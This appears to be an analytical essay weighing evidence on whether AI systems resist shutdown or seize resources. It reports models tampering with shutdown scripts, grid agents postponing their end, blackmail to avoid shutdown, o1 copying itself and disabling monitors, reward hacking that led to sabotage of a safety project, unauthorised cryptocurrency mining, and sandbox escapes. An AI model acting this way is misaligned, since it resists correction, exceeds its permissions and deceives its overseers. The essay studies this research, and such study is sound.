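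Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, so a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

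Reward is only part of the explanation, because models also make things up before this kind of training begins. They first learn by imitating text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the text, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

Guessing does little to support the argument about seizing resources. It happens within one episode, requires no planning, and would be just as common in a model that did not pursue points beyond the current question.

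### Solving problems past a shutdown warning

Researchers have also tested whether models protect their chance to keep answering. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs in the first trials. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

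Palisade's fuller study (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive assessment so far. When they were not told to comply with the shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got past it and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

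Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction clearly put shutdown ahead of the current task. Thorstad reports that it fell to 2% when shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Chin gives about 90% for the same model under the strongest wording. These can't be the same measurement, so it is best not to rely on the 2% or the 90%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, replied in 2025 that ambiguous instructions explained the result. The user had told the models to solve the problems, and a later message said that carrying on would end the session. It wasn't clear which instruction took priority, or how a model should comply. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared when the two researchers told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems.

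It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that someone could wipe them and install a more capable system. This counts against the idea that the models were protecting a lifetime total of answers, because they would then lose far more from being wiped than from an hour's interruption and should have resisted harder. But in Palisade's own tests, models resisted more after learning that nobody would run them again. The two teams used different wording, and their results together leave open how much permanence matters to these models.

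When plainly instructed to allow a shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 went from resisting about nine times in ten to almost never. The point-per-answer objective gives no credit for obedience, so a system pursuing it would change its choice only if the instruction changed what it expected to gain or lose. The two models' behavior looks much more like that of a system trying to work out what its user wants. Grok 4's 72% resistance rate is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, though a strong habit of finishing the current task could produce it.

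Palisade's researchers suggested that such a habit might come from training on mathematics and code. If the reward depends mainly on the final answer, Chin explains, training may encourage a model to work around whatever is in its way, including some of its instructions. This is plausible, but the shutdown experiments didn't test it, because the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. Testing it would require training two copies of a model that differed only in this reward and giving both the same warning.

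### How much can a shutdown test prove?

People sometimes use these results to argue that we couldn't switch off a dangerous AI. Thorstad breaks the argument into three claims. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems probably will too, unless people intervene. The third is that some of those will resist even when their actions would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. He thinks that few people will dispute the first two claims, but that the tests give little support to the third.

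One of his reasons is that no model in Palisade's study was doing anything harmful when the shutdown was due. Another is that this was a single study of a single task. He adds that most of the problem came from Grok 4, so one could read the results for the other 12 models as evidence against widespread resistance. He also says that clearer instructions seem to remove the problem.

The most important of these limits is that no harm was involved. A model that finishes a sum despite a confusing warning hasn't had to choose between its task and anyone's safety. The point about Grok 4 is less comforting, because a danger in one company's model still threatens everyone if that model is capable enough.

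Thorstad also argues that an AI that prefers to keep running might still prefer to stop once someone asks it to. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he says so. A request to shut down is evidence that something may be going wrong, and a system that cares about people's wishes would also have a reason to respect it.

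Neither reason would influence a machine that pursued only its point per answer. If its operators urgently asked it to stop because it was about to cause a disaster, their alarm would matter only as evidence that its run might soon end, and perhaps that the disaster would reduce the supply of questions. Thorstad's reply therefore describes what to expect from systems trained on a wide range of human concerns, and the drop in o3's and GPT-5's resistance suggests that this expectation is reasonable for them.

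Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár (2023). They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, even one with strange consequences in new situations. As in Turner's worlds, most of these functions favour staying on. Thorstad asks what you would do if you found an unattended albino snake. You have probably never faced this choice, but you have learned not to steal, and the number of other things you could do with the snake makes little difference. Models also generalise from their training, so the functions aren't equally likely.

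### Agents that collect coins

A much simpler experiment comes closer to the thought experiment's running total of points. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to move around a grid and collect coins. The game ends after a fixed number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that postpones the end. In Thorstad's example from this work, pressing the button extends the game from two moves to five, which gives the agent time to collect both coins. Agents with ordinary training often learn to press the button.

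Here, the agent learns to postpone its own shutdown because its reward adds up over an episode and it can make the episode longer. Pressing the button leads to more coins, so training strengthens that behavior whether or not the agent understands or fears shutdown. DeepSeek's reward for a single answer doesn't work this way, because the model gets nothing extra for arranging another question. The grid would be a better model of a long task in which an agent earned more for each item it completed and could extend the time allowed.

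Cullen and colleagues then changed the reward so that the agents had no preference between longer and shorter games. These agents chose the game's length at random, but collected nearly as many coins as possible whatever the length. This kind of reward is a promising way to stop an agent from fighting for more time. Thorstad objects that it can make an agent miss out on a lot, because if the longer game offered a thousand coins instead of two, the agent would still choose the short game half the time. A question-answering service built like this might likewise pass up a harmless chance to keep running, even if its users wanted more answers.

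### Models with a stated goal

Other experiments give a model a goal in its instructions and then threaten it. In a June 2025 study, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and was going to shut it down that afternoon. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

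The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals, and they hadn't seen such harmful behaviour in ordinary use. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it. Claude was also more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, so tests may underestimate the problem when a model recognises them as tests.

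Chin reports that Anthropic later cut the rate in its own test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero. This is good evidence that training can remove a particular response to the threat of shutdown, but weaker evidence about the underlying motive, because Anthropic's researchers found other bad behaviour in later tests, including secretly tampering with code.

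Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how much a strongly worded goal changes a model's behaviour. When OpenAI's o1 had such a goal and found messages saying that it would soon be replaced, it tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests. In a related test, it tried to disable the system monitoring it about 5% of the time. Without the strong wording, it did so less than 1% of the time. The lower rate is reassuring about models given ordinary instructions, but less so about models that a careless user tells to maximise one number at all costs.

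Apollo described these as tests of capability. They show that o1 could recognise copying itself as a step towards a goal, an ability that the argument about seizing resources requires. They provide little evidence of how often a model would copy itself in ordinary use.

### Cheating that spread

Rewarding a model for cheating during training may affect its behavior well beyond the task on which it cheated. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks in which they knew cheating was possible. The training rewarded code that passed the tests, whether or not it solved the problem.

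The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour worsened at about the same time. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project that would help detect cheating. It tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage.

In some training runs, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Because the reward was the same in both cases, this result suggests that the other misbehaviour depended on what the model associated with cheating. It gives less support to the explanation that the model had come to want high scores and was protecting its ability to get them. A model that has read a great deal of human writing may associate forbidden cheating with bad character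 in general, and permitted cheating with playing a game.

The finding makes the danger broader and the original argument less central. A reward for passing tests can produce a model that works against its developers, even without an open-ended goal. Such a model might steal computers because it predicts that a malicious AI would, rather than to answer more questions. The experiment began with documents about cheating and tasks chosen for their loopholes, so 12% isn't an estimate for the models that companies release.

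### Taking processors and leaving the test

Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported an incident that looks more like an actual seizure of computing power. It happened while they were training an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes security alerts about traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. After comparing the alerts with the training records, they concluded that the agent had made an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although it had not been prompted to do either.

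This was an unauthorised use of resources, and it happened during training by reward. But the mining doesn't seem to have helped the agent with its tasks. Cryptocurrency earned no reward, and the processors would have been more useful for training. This matters because the thought experiment predicts that a machine will take resources because they raise its score. The agent may have been trying things that people often do with servers, or had some use for money that nobody has identified. The ROME team called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of using tools under this kind of training, but we would want to see what the agent did with the money before accepting that interpretation.

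By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are more serious than a model misbehaving in a fictional office because they affected computers outside the tests. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that month that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies.

An escape alone doesn't show whether the agent was after a better test score. An agent told to break into a practice target might attack a real system because it mistook it for part of the exercise. It might also look outside for the answers, or want to stay outside after the test ended. Only the last would suggest a goal that extended beyond the episode. Copies left running, or later attempts to regain access, would help distinguish these explanations. METR's study of agents inside AI companies, described earlier,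 found mostly a readiness to overstep limits to finish hard tasks, which fits the first two explanations better.

Anthropic has also measured how often its models go beyond their limits in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off area for running software). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

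The drop from 39% to 3.1% in a more capable model counts against the idea that greater ability inevitably brings more seizure, and would be expected if developers can train the behaviour away. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may be limited to situations that the model identifies as possible tests.

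Even the lower rate would matter if agents often met such weak barriers. An agent with a 3.1% chance of taking each opportunity would have about a 96% chance of taking at least one out of 100 independent opportunities. But the scenarios were built to offer opportunities that a well-run system wouldn't.

### The Riemann hypothesis, solved without the planet

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the task that led to disaster in Minsky's example. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic, the attempt unintentionally produced a new result. Claude offered to write a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work.

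On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

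Because the proof was checked in Lean, there was no panel of experts for Claude to influence, and nobody had to trust Claude or find it persuasive. People could accept the proof before they understood it, which was useful because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge describes a collaboration in a statement quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline starts on 6 October, with a result OpenAI announced, and ends on 16 November. Torres, summarising Quanta Magazine's account, describes months of repeated work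 with Claude under expert guidance.

Alpöge hasn't said how much computing power this took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reasonably points out that he works for a company with enormous computing resources, so an ordinary subscriber probably couldn't have done the same. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes gives a rough idea of the scale of a large effort. Its agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on that problem and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

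That is a lot of computing power for one project, but a large company can decide to pay for it. In the Riemann case, a mathematician chose the problem and steered the search, and his employer had the computers. Nobody has reported that Claude took more computing power for itself.

Minsky's example assumes that solving a famous problem would take far more computing power than the AI's owners would provide. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls Bostrom's version, in which an AI turns the solar system into computronium to find the proof. The real proof needed new ideas and far less than a planet's worth of computing hardware. A problem that has gone unsolved for more than 150 years can be solved with resources a company would willingly supply, so a problem's difficulty is weaker evidence than it seemed that an AI would have reason to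 seize resources to solve it.

An AI that is too pessimistic about ordinary methods has more reason to try extreme ones, and before the announcement almost everyone underestimated what ordinary work could achieve. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. If Minsky's AI had believed that figure, it would have considered seizing the world's computers worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 in 2,000, even though patient work with a mathematician would have been enough.

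People have also drawn opposite conclusions about danger from the proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including research that makes AI more capable. Williams points out that the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Seizing resources is more like planning a wedding than proving a theorem in that it depends on how other people react and no program can check the plan in advance.

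Neither reading shows what an unlimited maximiser would do, because Claude wasn't one. It had been given a particular problem, and a proof would complete the job. As far as anyone knows, it had no count of answers to increase afterwards. A machine rewarded with one point per answer would have left the proof until it ran out of easier questions. Claude was also working with people who wanted it to succeed and could give it more computing power, so asking for more was a much better option than stealing it.
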